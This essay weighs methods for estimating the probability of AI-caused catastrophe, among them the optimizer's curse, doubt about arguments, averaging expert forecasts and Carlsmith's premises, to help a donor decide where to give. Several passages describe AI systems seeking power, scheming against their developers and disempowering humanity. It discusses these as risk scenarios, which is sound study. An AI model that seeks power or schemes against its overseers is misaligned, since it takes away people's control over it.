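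To find the mean she needs the variance that remains after the correction, which is the square of the remaining standard deviation. It is 0.8 for the speculative cause and 0.5 for the grounded one. For a bell curve in log<sub>10</sub> units, the mean is 10 raised to the power of (centre + 1.151 × variance), so

speculative: −4.2 + 1.151 × 0.8 = −3.28, or about 0.05%

grounded: −4 + 1.151 × 0.5 = −3.42, or about 0.04%

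and the speculative cause is ahead again.

A donor who wants to maximise expected value should use the means. Suppose she is 99% sure that some danger has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but gives a 1% chance to an argument that the risk is really 10%. Her median is one in a million, but her overall probability of extinction is about 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%, a thousand times higher. If she used the median, she would ignore the possibility that accounts for nearly all of the danger.

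The speculative cause is similar. After the correction, its true risk has only about a 0.7% chance of being above 1%, but that possibility accounts for roughly a third of the mean. titotal's headline figures are also medians, so they don't directly show how much expected harm a donor could prevent by choosing one cause over another.

But the speculative cause's lead has fallen from a factor of 100 to about 1.4. The grounded cause is the better choice if extra work on it removes even twice as large a share of the risk as extra work on the speculative cause does.

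### Choosing the prior

The result also depends heavily on how wide the prior is. Here are the corrected figures for the same two estimates with three spreads, counting any probability above 100% as 100%.

| Spread of the prior | Speculative: median | Speculative: mean | Grounded: median | Grounded: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0017% | 0.0032% | 0.0025% | 0.0043% |
| 1 | 0.006% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
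| 2 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The grounded cause is ahead on both measures with the narrowest prior, and the speculative cause is ahead on both with the widest. The donor has no obvious way to decide which prior is right, because nobody has a list of the true probabilities of extinction, whereas BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that this makes the correction unworkable for most of the causes that effective altruists care about. The correction works well for an organisation that has records of its past estimates and their results. New causes rarely have such records, and people who guess instead may end up overconfident. The post recommends looking for opportunities that seem good when assessed in several different ways.

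GiveWell also thought that a formal correction was rarely practical, but it still wanted donors to correct informally, using intuition as the prior. Coverage Critic replies that this is ordinary good judgement and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is. The objection to the label seems right, but a donor who refuses to choose a prior and takes the 10% at face value has in effect chosen an extremely wide one, and she has no better evidence for it than for an intuitive one.

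The shape of the prior also matters. GiveWell considered a claim that some action is worth *X*, with an error as large as *X*. Its prior was a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1. The corrected value is then *X* ÷ (*X*<sup>2</sup> + 1), which falls as *X* rises above 1. It is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and 0.01 when *X* is 100.

This is a reasonable way to treat a stranger who threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he is given five dollars. But an ordinary bell curve treats a value 100 times its spread as practically impossible, so the prior almost rules out enormous stakes before anyone looks at the evidence. With a bell curve in log units, as in the worked case, a higher estimate always raises the corrected figure.

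Jim Buhler, commenting on titotal's post, raised a further problem with comparing different kinds of causes. Someone who has studied many global health programmes has good reason to doubt that a new one is vastly better than the rest. It is much less clear that the same doubt should apply to work on existential risk, which might be far better than any health programme or far worse. Buhler argued that without a prior that covers both, the curse gives no reason to lower the estimate for existential risk work.

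### Do the assumptions produce the result?

Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought titotal's choice of settings fully explained the factor of 50,000. The true probabilities varied by a factor of only about 100, while the errors spanned around eight orders of magnitude, so the ranking had to be mostly noise. He thought real threats differ by much more than a factor of 100, though he admitted his case for smaller errors was very weak.

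titotal answered with new runs in which the exponent and the standard deviation of the errors were both 1.5. In one of them, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude worse than the least dangerous. The median overestimate across the runs was still more than 100. That is good evidence that the curse can be large under milder assumptions. It also shows how little weight the original figure can bear, since fairly modest changes reduced it by a factor of several hundred.

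The model also leaves out shared errors, which would probably reduce the overestimate further. For example, a forecaster who exaggerates how fragile civilisation is will overestimate many threats at once, and their order may not change.

Jack_S, also in the comments, raised a more serious objection, that the model's power law nearly excludes high-probability threats by assumption. The arithmetic supports him. With titotal's settings, a threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being more than 1% likely to cause extinction, so a set of 100 threats has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. And because no estimate can exceed 100%, nobody can overestimate a risk by a factor of 50,000 unless the true risk is below 1 in 50,000, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous disputes that its risk is that low.

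titotal's reason for using a power law is that many measures of danger roughly follow one, including the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks. The post concedes that these patterns compare large and small events of the same kind, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat, and names the power law as the likeliest place for the argument to go wrong. titotal adds that many natural patterns have fewer extreme cases than a power law, which would make the curse worse.

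The assumption that most threats are small has some support. If forecasters make hundredfold errors and many threats really had a 1% chance of causing extinction, a long list of estimates should include quite a few near 100%, and published lists don't. But a world with one large danger and many tiny ones could produce much the same list as titotal's world, so readers can't use the model to determine whether AI is the large one.

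titotal's reply to people who distrust the whole exercise is that estimates of existential risk have no better empirical grounding, so they deserve the same scepticism. This is another parity argument. It works against someone who dismisses the simulation and accepts an intuitive p(doom), but it gives no reason to believe the factor of 50,000.

### Evidence after the ranking

titotal argues that a threat's position at the top of the list is new information that can justify lowering its estimate by several orders of magnitude, even if we have learned nothing else about the threat. Companies in an auction reason in the same way. The winner probably valued the item more highly than everyone else did, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate of its value.

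Jack_S objected that people have learned a lot about AI since anyone first ranked it. Several people identified the danger independently, often before anyone put numbers on it. AI has since become far more capable, and researchers have seen signs of systems scheming against their developers. This evidence isn't subject to the curse in the same way, because nobody chose it for producing the highest estimate.

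Agreement among independent forecasters could greatly raise the corrected estimate. Suppose four forecasters independently reach 10% for the speculative cause, each with an error of 2 log units. Averaging their estimates in log units reduces the error to 1 and raises the weight on the forecast from 0.2 to 0.5. With the prior from the worked case, the corrected median rises from 0.006% to 0.1% and the mean from 0.05% to about 0.4%, both ten times the figures for the grounded cause.

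titotal doubts that the estimates for AI are independent. On the post's account, Yudkowsky became convinced of the danger early and founded the rationalist movement, a community devoted to better reasoning. Effective altruists mixed closely with it from the start, which made them more likely to overestimate certain risks in the rankings that they, including Ord, later published. If the first estimate was too high, the others may have inherited the error. People who have only ever estimated the risk from AI aren't safe either, since they are usually giving an estimate for AI, and not for supervolcanoes, because somebody else ranked AI highly.

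Jack_S called this an extraordinary claim. It would require Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers in China to have absorbed a mistaken belief from the culture around them without being persuaded by the arguments. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. But people can be persuaded by an argument and still copy the number that comes with it, so the independent evidence that AI is dangerous may be much stronger than that for the 10% figure.

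titotal also argues that further scrutiny won't correct the error as it would in medicine, where repeated trials eventually show whether a drug works. No experiment directly tests the probability of extinction, and the participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly changed their minds. Even if discussion reduced a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high. GiveWell sharply reduces its estimate for deworming because so much of it depends on a single trial, and titotal found no similar correction in published estimates of existential risk.

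Another commenter, Daniel_Friedrich, asked what he would have to believe to hold a lower estimate. His own p(doom) came from several scenarios, including a 20% chance of an AI that turns everything into computing hardware for some arbitrary goal. It seemed to him that he could lower the total only by becoming confident that AGI is extremely hard to build, which went against the trends and hardly seemed modest.

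He is right that the correction gives no hint about which belief to change. But a forecaster can spread the doubt across several beliefs. If her 20% depends on five claims and she halves her probability for each, given the ones before it, her estimate falls to about 0.6%, although she hasn't become sure that any of them is false.

### Choosing the highest estimate anyway

The donor may still be right to fund the threat with the highest estimate. In a comment on titotal's post, MaxReith pointed out that this remains the best strategy in the model where all threats have equally large errors. If the threats also share a prior, the correction moves every estimate towards it by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Choosing a grounded threat with a lower estimate can be better only if the errors differ in size, as they did in the run with 50 threats of each kind.

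Jack_S thought that great uncertainty could even be a reason to work on a cause. If AI might be either a negligible danger or an enormous one, research that shows which it is could redirect a lot of other people's money and careers. This is a good argument for funding research that could settle the question, but a weaker one for other work on AI safety. titotal would doubt that such research can reduce the uncertainty enough.

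titotal concludes that it would be "straight up crazy" to put all our effort into a single existential risk. Some commenters took the curse itself to imply that donors should spread their money, since the top cause probably isn't the most dangerous one. But a commenter called simon replied that the cause with the highest estimate may still be more likely than any other to be the best, and then every dollar spent elsewhere does less good in expectation.

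MaxReith supplied the missing assumption that additional work on a cause achieves less as more people take it up. A $10,000 donation is too small to affect how much further work achieves, so the donor can reasonably give it all to the cause with the highest corrected value. A foundation with a billion dollars may use up the best opportunities in one cause before it has spent the money. The less sure it is that this cause is the best, the sooner it should start funding others.

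## How much should one model's output count when the model may be wrong?

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall chance also has to allow for a mistake in the argument:

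P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

where X is the catastrophe. In their example, the reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second product alone comes to one in a million, so she should put the risk about a thousand times higher than the report does.

The formula gives a weighted average of the report's estimate and the reader's *fallback*, the probability she would give if she learned that the argument was worthless. The less she trusts the argument, the closer the result is to her fallback. This is similar to shrinking an estimate towards a prior, except that she averages the probabilities rather than their logarithms.

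Take a donor whose fallback is 1%. If she hears an estimate of 90% and gives the argument behind it a 10% chance of being sound, her own probability should be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099

or about 10%. If she gives the argument only a 1% chance, the result is about 2%. If she hears an estimate of 1 in 100,000 and is 99% sure of the argument, she gets

0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000, which is 11 times the estimate she heard. Doubt pulls high estimates down and very low ones up, and it hardly changes an estimate that was already close to her fallback.

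A little doubt about an argument can make a tiny estimate a thousand times larger, but only a lot of doubt can make a high estimate small. The adjusted estimate can't be lower than the original multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. Suppose the donor agrees that Yudkowsky's argument, if sound, makes doom 99.5% likely once someone builds superintelligence. If she gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound, she can't put that risk below about 10%. To put it at 1%, she has to be about 99% sure that the argument fails.

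But the donor needs some reason to trust an argument even 10%. Nobody would give Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary alien landing a 10% chance just because they announced it confidently.

A personal p(doom) also differs from a calculation in that a person can allow for the possibility of being mistaken before giving a figure, which no calculation can fully do. Yudkowsky's 99.5% should already reflect any doubts he has about his argument, so the donor needs to add only her own.

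### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments are unsound. One study they cite estimated that, if every medical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Simple calculations also go wrong, even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong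 about 1–2% of the time.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, started up, physicists estimated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would consume the planet. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

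The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the accelerator had been running for five years. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but anyone who asks the question must live on a planet that survived. After correcting for this, they got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate probability of disaster for the case where the argument is unsound.

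*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. When discussing the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify a number that small.

Several independent arguments can justify much more confidence than one. If three arguments for safety each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Mangano and a colleague defended the collider's safety in roughly this way. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once, and that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments that share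 a theory can fail together, so three of them may justify little more confidence than one.

The fallback is usually the hardest number to choose, and it can determine the answer. In the donor's third calculation, the fallback of 1% accounted for about nine-tenths of the final probability. Lowering it to 0.01% changes the result from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 92,000, and raising it to 10% changes the result to about 1 in 1,000. The formula shows that she shouldn't take the model's 1 in 100,000 at face value, but to replace it she has to choose a fallback that has even less support.

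Ord and colleagues faced this problem with the Large Hadron Collider. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk was then acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given an unsound safety case, was below 0.15%. They thought anyone who chose such a low figure should justify it. A physicist could reply that a mistake in a proof of safety is no evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues accept something close to this for trivial actions. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but holding on to it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out.

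### What a single figure hides

Calling an argument either sound or unsound allows for only two possible levels of risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates tried to describe the whole range of possible levels for AI. It was an entry for the Future Fund's contest and later won a third prize of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Joe Carlsmith's analysis. One step was that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and another was that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the typical answers for the six steps gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, assuming someone builds AGI.

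A computer then picked one person's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

Many results were low because the answers are multiplied together, so a single low answer makes the product low however high the others are. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

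Bates took the method from a paper on why astronomers have found no sign of aliens, and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of it. In his example, God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, and none if it lands tails. The average number is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

An average can also hide what someone should do. In the comments on the essay, Bates imagined a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that the chance is 50% if someone called Smith wired the house and 1% if anyone else did. At 50% the owner should rewire it or sell, and at 1% they need to do very little, so the sensible first step is to find out who did the wiring. Bates recommends spending much more on the equivalent question for AI, particularly on whether people could contain a system that was trying to take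 over.

The spread can also greatly change the value of safety research. Doubling the odds of survival lowers a 50% risk by 16.7 percentage points. But if the 50% reflects an even chance that AI safety is very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, doubling the odds lowers the first risk by 0.5 points and the second by 1 point, for an average of about 0.7. The research is then worth about one-twentieth as much, although p(doom) is still 50%.

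That holds only if the work can't affect which of the two situations people are in. Suppose the risk is 1% if a few careful companies control AGI and 99% if everyone can build it. A law restricting AGI to those companies could then remove nearly all the danger. Bates's survey doesn't show which kind of uncertainty its respondents had in mind, so the many low results don't mean working on AI safety has little value.

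### Which average to bet on

The essay's headline figure for the risk, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds in the 5,000 results, converted back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%. The choice of average mattered because 1.6% was low enough for the Future Fund's largest prize, while 9.65% was too high even for the second largest.

If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, the overall probability must be at least 2.5%, so 1.6% can't be right.

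A bet shows why the ordinary average is the right one here. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone's chance of winning is 1% or 49%. She gets $80 if she wins and loses $20 if she doesn't. She will win 25% of the time, so she gains $5 on average. If she used the geometric mean of the odds instead, she would put her chance of winning at only about 9% and turn down the bet.

A commenter also noticed that the random drawing couldn't have changed the ordinary average, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when a computer draws the answers independently. Multiplying the ordinary averages for the six questions gives 9.74%, and missing answers probably explain the small difference from 9.65%. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had used geometric means of odds for each question. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from how Bates averaged the answers, so it doesn't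 show that uncertainty makes catastrophe less likely.

Bates cares more about the distribution than about either average, and admits that the method works badly if the answers to different questions are correlated. The method also depends on Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires every step to happen. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would probably give a higher figure. A few extreme answers also had a large effect. When Bates left out the most extreme tenth of the answers, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

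Combining different experts' opinions is harder. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds was slightly more accurate on 856 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

The ordinary average makes sense if the experts are using rival models and the donor can't tell which is right, because she is then in the same position as the person betting on the coin. For example, if she thinks the two groups in the eight-week study of AI risk are equally likely to have the right picture of AI, she should bet on the ordinary average of their final medians, which is about 10%. The geometric mean may do better if each expert has seen part of the evidence and has already allowed for being wrong.

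Sometimes neither works. In one game, three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and say that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can be holding the king, so the third player is certain to win, even though any average of the two estimates is 50%.

### Belief and Plausibility

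People who disagree don't have to settle on one probability. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine opinions, covers the two kinds of average and also methods that keep a set of probabilities. Another approach is to record how much evidence people have separately from which way it points. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes doing this for AI, using a method that risk analysts developed for other problems.

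Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

- How likely is a star? One of the three sides she has seen has a star, so she might say 1/3.
- How strong is the evidence for a star? She knows of one starred side out of six, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are definitely blank, so the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this *Plausibility*.

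The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of the die she knows nothing about. If she saw the other three sides, both numbers would equal the probability.

For AI, Lohn would have each expert give three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty that catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

Belief = *C*

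Plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

Under these formulas, two people can have the same Belief but very different probabilities. At the start of the eight-week study, the worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics'. Lohn shows that the following numbers would produce those estimates.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
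|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

Both groups have a Belief of 0.0005, so they agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics think they also have a lot of evidence against it, while the worried group thinks nobody knows much either way. They would learn more from discussing the reasons for expecting safety than from revisiting the case for doom.

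Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups thought like this. Nobody asked them for the three numbers, and they started from different historical comparisons, which suggests that their Beliefs differed.

The example also shows that a probability can mean very little when someone is almost completely ignorant. The worried group's 25% is the ratio of two tiny numbers. If *N* were 0.0005 instead of 0.0015, the probability would be 50%, although ignorance would still be above 99%. The formula leaves out *I*. Dividing *I* equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would be just as natural, and it would give the sceptics about 25% and the worried group about 50%.

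Combining experts' judgments is difficult with this method too. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on which rule the analyst uses to handle conflict between the experts.

| What the rest means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
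| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the top row, two independent experts each have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so their combined Belief is higher than either expert's alone. In the other rows, they also have strong evidence against it, which outweighs the evidence for it. Dempster's rule spreads the conflict between the experts proportionally over the other numbers, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts are independent, so they don't suit two people who have read the same articles.

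Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that there are several rules, with strange and varied results. Experts may also be worse at estimating Belief than probability, since they have had less practice. Both Belief and probability put numbers on something nobody can know, and Lohn mainly aims to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, not to measure it more accurately.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. A donor could ask the fundraiser who quotes 95% the same two questions. She would probably find the answers more useful than the triplets, because she can't work out from them how much to give when Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is 99.85%.

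### One long calculation or several separate reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thinks donors should limit how much any uncertain calculation can affect their decisions. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he contrasts two ways of choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely.

In *sequence thinking*, the donor uses a single calculation to estimate how much good each charity does per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for her doubts. In Karnofsky's example, she halves the vaccine charity's figure twice. She cuts the space charity's by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% because the organisation may be less competent, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccine charity, and by another 95% because charities like it have a worse record. That leaves the space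 charity with 1/8,000 of its original figure and the vaccine charity with a quarter. But if the space charity's original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, it still has the higher estimate.

In *cluster thinking*, the donor looks at the choice from several angles and weights each conclusion by how reliable it is. The calculation favours the space charity, but it gets little weight because it could easily be wrong. Expert opinion, past results and the quality of the organisation all favour vaccines, and the donor is fairly sure of them. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times better.

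Karnofsky's main reason for limiting the weight of any one model is that a single bad number or missing step can throw a long calculation badly off. He adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate. He also imagines a drunk person who has worked out that jumping from a height is a wonderful idea. That person shouldn't try to correct the calculation for drunkenness, because the same drunk mind would be making the correction. A firm rule against doing strange and dangerous things while drunk works much better.

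The formula from *Probing the Improbable* leads to the opposite conclusion when the stakes are large. If a donor gives a 1% chance to a model on which AI work is 100,000 times as valuable as malaria nets, the model adds about 1,000 to the expected ratio, and her 99% doubt doesn't change the ranking. Karnofsky would answer that she can't reliably tell 1% from 0.001%, so she shouldn't let that number alone decide the ranking.

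He admits that his rule has the odd consequence that a donor might give "this charity seems better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". If there are large differences between causes, she will sometimes miss them. She may also count the same evidence twice, because experts often base their opinions on past results that she counts as a separate consideration.

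Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it makes assumptions visible and leads people to ideas that convention would rule out. He at first resisted other effective altruists' views on the most worrying global catastrophes because they looked to him like naive chains of logic, but he gave them more weight when he learned how much research lay behind them. He would use long calculations to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

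A cap on uncertain arguments is most useful against *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone uses an enormous payoff to make a tiny probability seem decisive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. That is true of most published estimates. But when donors justify AI work by the value of a very long future, the payoff can be enormous even if p(doom) is 10%, and Karnofsky's cap would apply to that part of the calculation.

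### When to spread the money

As simon argued in reply to titotal, doubt about which cause is best doesn't by itself give a donor a reason to fund several. Suppose cause A has a 20% chance of saving 10,000 lives with her money and otherwise saves nobody, while cause B is sure to save 1,000. Giving everything to A saves 2,000 lives on average. If she splits the money equally and the lives saved are proportional to the amount given, the average falls to 1,500.

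Splitting does guarantee that she saves at least 500 people, and some donors would accept a lower average for that. But if she wants the world protected against several dangers, she should look at what everyone is funding. Other donors may already have spread their money across those dangers, in which case hers can go wherever it does the most good.

The diminishing returns MaxReith described give a foundation a reason to spread its money across causes. Suppose it has $100 million to divide between causes A and B, and the good it does in each grows with the square root of what it spends there. If its model of A is right, the same spending does ten times as much good in A as in B, and if the model is wrong, spending on A does no good. The best amount to give to A depends on how much the foundation trusts the model.

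| Chance that the model of A is right | If returns are constant | If returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 million | $80 million |
| 10% | any amount | $50 million |
| 5% | nothing | $20 million |

With constant returns, a small drop in the foundation's confidence in the model when it is near 10% can move the whole $100 million from one cause to the other. With diminishing returns, the split changes gradually, so the foundation doesn't lose much if its confidence is slightly wrong.

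A foundation can also spread its money to learn. GiveWell investigated global health, animal suffering, global catastrophic risks and American intellectual property law at the same time, although under some values one of them would clearly have been the best. Karnofsky thought that people who rely on sequence thinking tend to settle on their best guess too early and stop looking for evidence against it. A small grant in an unfamiliar cause may be worth making for what the funder learns from it, even if a larger one wouldn't be.

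### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Sometimes a donor or government doesn't need an accurate probability, because the same policy is worthwhile at every probability that people seriously defend. A break-even calculation can show when this is so. On the figures used earlier to compare AI safety with malaria nets, a catastrophe would destroy 10<sup>12</sup> years of life worth $100 each, or $100 trillion in all. If a policy removes 1% of the risk from AI, then

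value of the policy = 1% × p(doom) × $100 trillion = p(doom) × $1 trillion

A policy that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if p(doom) is above 0.1%. Both groups in the eight-week study should support it, since the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. A policy with the same effect that costs $50 billion is worthwhile only if p(doom) is above 5%, so the worried group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it.

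This can save a lot of argument, but it depends on the other numbers and on the range of estimates. If the $1 billion policy removes only half as much of the risk, it breaks even at 0.2% and the sceptics should reject it. Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, which would make the original policy worth less than $100 million.

A policy that everyone can accept may be far too weak if the danger is great. At a p(doom) of 20%, the sceptics' $1 billion policy is a bargain, but policies costing up to $200 billion would also be worthwhile if they removed another 1% of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whatever the risk, but that preference justifies rejecting stronger measures only if the high estimates are wrong.

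Waiting for better estimates has its own risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials to draw on. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to rely on experts' imprecise and contested judgements.

Bates suggests preparing one plan for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk one. In the high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In the low-risk world, they could treat AI as governments treat natural pandemics, with light precautions at first and a huge response if something goes wrong. The low-risk plan works only if people are still able to respond after the first serious failure. Yudkowsky denies that they would be, while Clara Collier thinks it fairly likely.

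## Does the case for prioritising AI risk rest on one number?

The fundraiser's pitch rests entirely on Yudkowsky's estimate, because it gave no other reason to worry about AI. The wider case for prioritising AI risk has other support, and even Yudkowsky's colleagues don't want donors to be as confident as he is. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who shares his pessimism, thinks that a non-expert who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as sure as its authors has made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave a reader extremely confident.

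Suppose a donor averages four estimates, giving equal weight to Yudkowsky's 99.5%, the 5% median from AI Impacts' survey, and the 3% and 0.38% that AI experts and superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. The average is 27%, though it is rough because the estimates answer somewhat different questions. Leaving out Yudkowsky lowers it to 2.8%. Even on the superforecasters' estimates alone, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, so she can put AI ahead of nuclear war without relying on Yudkowsky's estimate.

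The remaining figures are opinions too, so she still needs some reason to believe them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The Future Fund and Alex Bates both relied on an analysis by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

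1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that makes plans with a good understanding of what power would do for it (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
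4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first four multiply to 13.5%. His total was about 5%, so the last two together must come to roughly 37%.

Carlsmith puts less weight than many earlier writers on AI improving itself very quickly, or on one system taking over the world. He expects people to see quite a few smaller failures before a very damaging one, and much of his doubt about the fourth premise comes from the chance that they will respond well. Clara Collier's criticism of fast takeoff therefore weakens his argument much less than Yudkowsky's.

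A critic can also change one premise and recalculate the total, which nobody can do with Yudkowsky's 99.5%. Someone who gives the third premise 80% gets a total of about 10%, and someone who gives it 4% gets 0.5%.

Carlsmith called his own estimate "highly-unstable", and in the 13 months to May 2022 he raised it from 5% to more than 10%. A donor's decision therefore shouldn't depend on whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

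His estimate isn't fully independent of Yudkowsky's either. He cites Yudkowsky among earlier writers on the danger, and says that the friends and colleagues he discusses it with most are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it difficult. A donor who takes the 5% on trust should give it less weight than an independent opinion. If she works through the premises and finds them convincing, their origin matters much less.

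### Should anyone multiply the premises?

Multiplying several probabilities usually gives a small number, and Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns against estimating anything this way. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had got through four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, while prediction-market prices implied 74%.

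Yudkowsky thinks Silver didn't allow for how much Trump's early victories would reveal. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so he has a better chance in the fifth. In other cases, people forget that an outcome can happen in more than one way. They also avoid assigning probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

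The method matters because it can produce low estimates of AI risk as well as moderate ones. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that someone eventually builds superintelligent agents. He then gave a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it is able to overpower everyone. So

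0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

or 2.6%. He said he had taken each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed.

Harms doubts that Bentham's Bulldog adjusted the figures enough. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than people hoped, and better methods are more likely to fail as well. Raising the third figure from 30% to 60% and the fourth from 40% to 60% would triple the total to 7.8%. The 2.6% also leaves out the risk that people deliberately use an obedient AI to do something terrible, which Bentham's Bulldog separately put at 8%.

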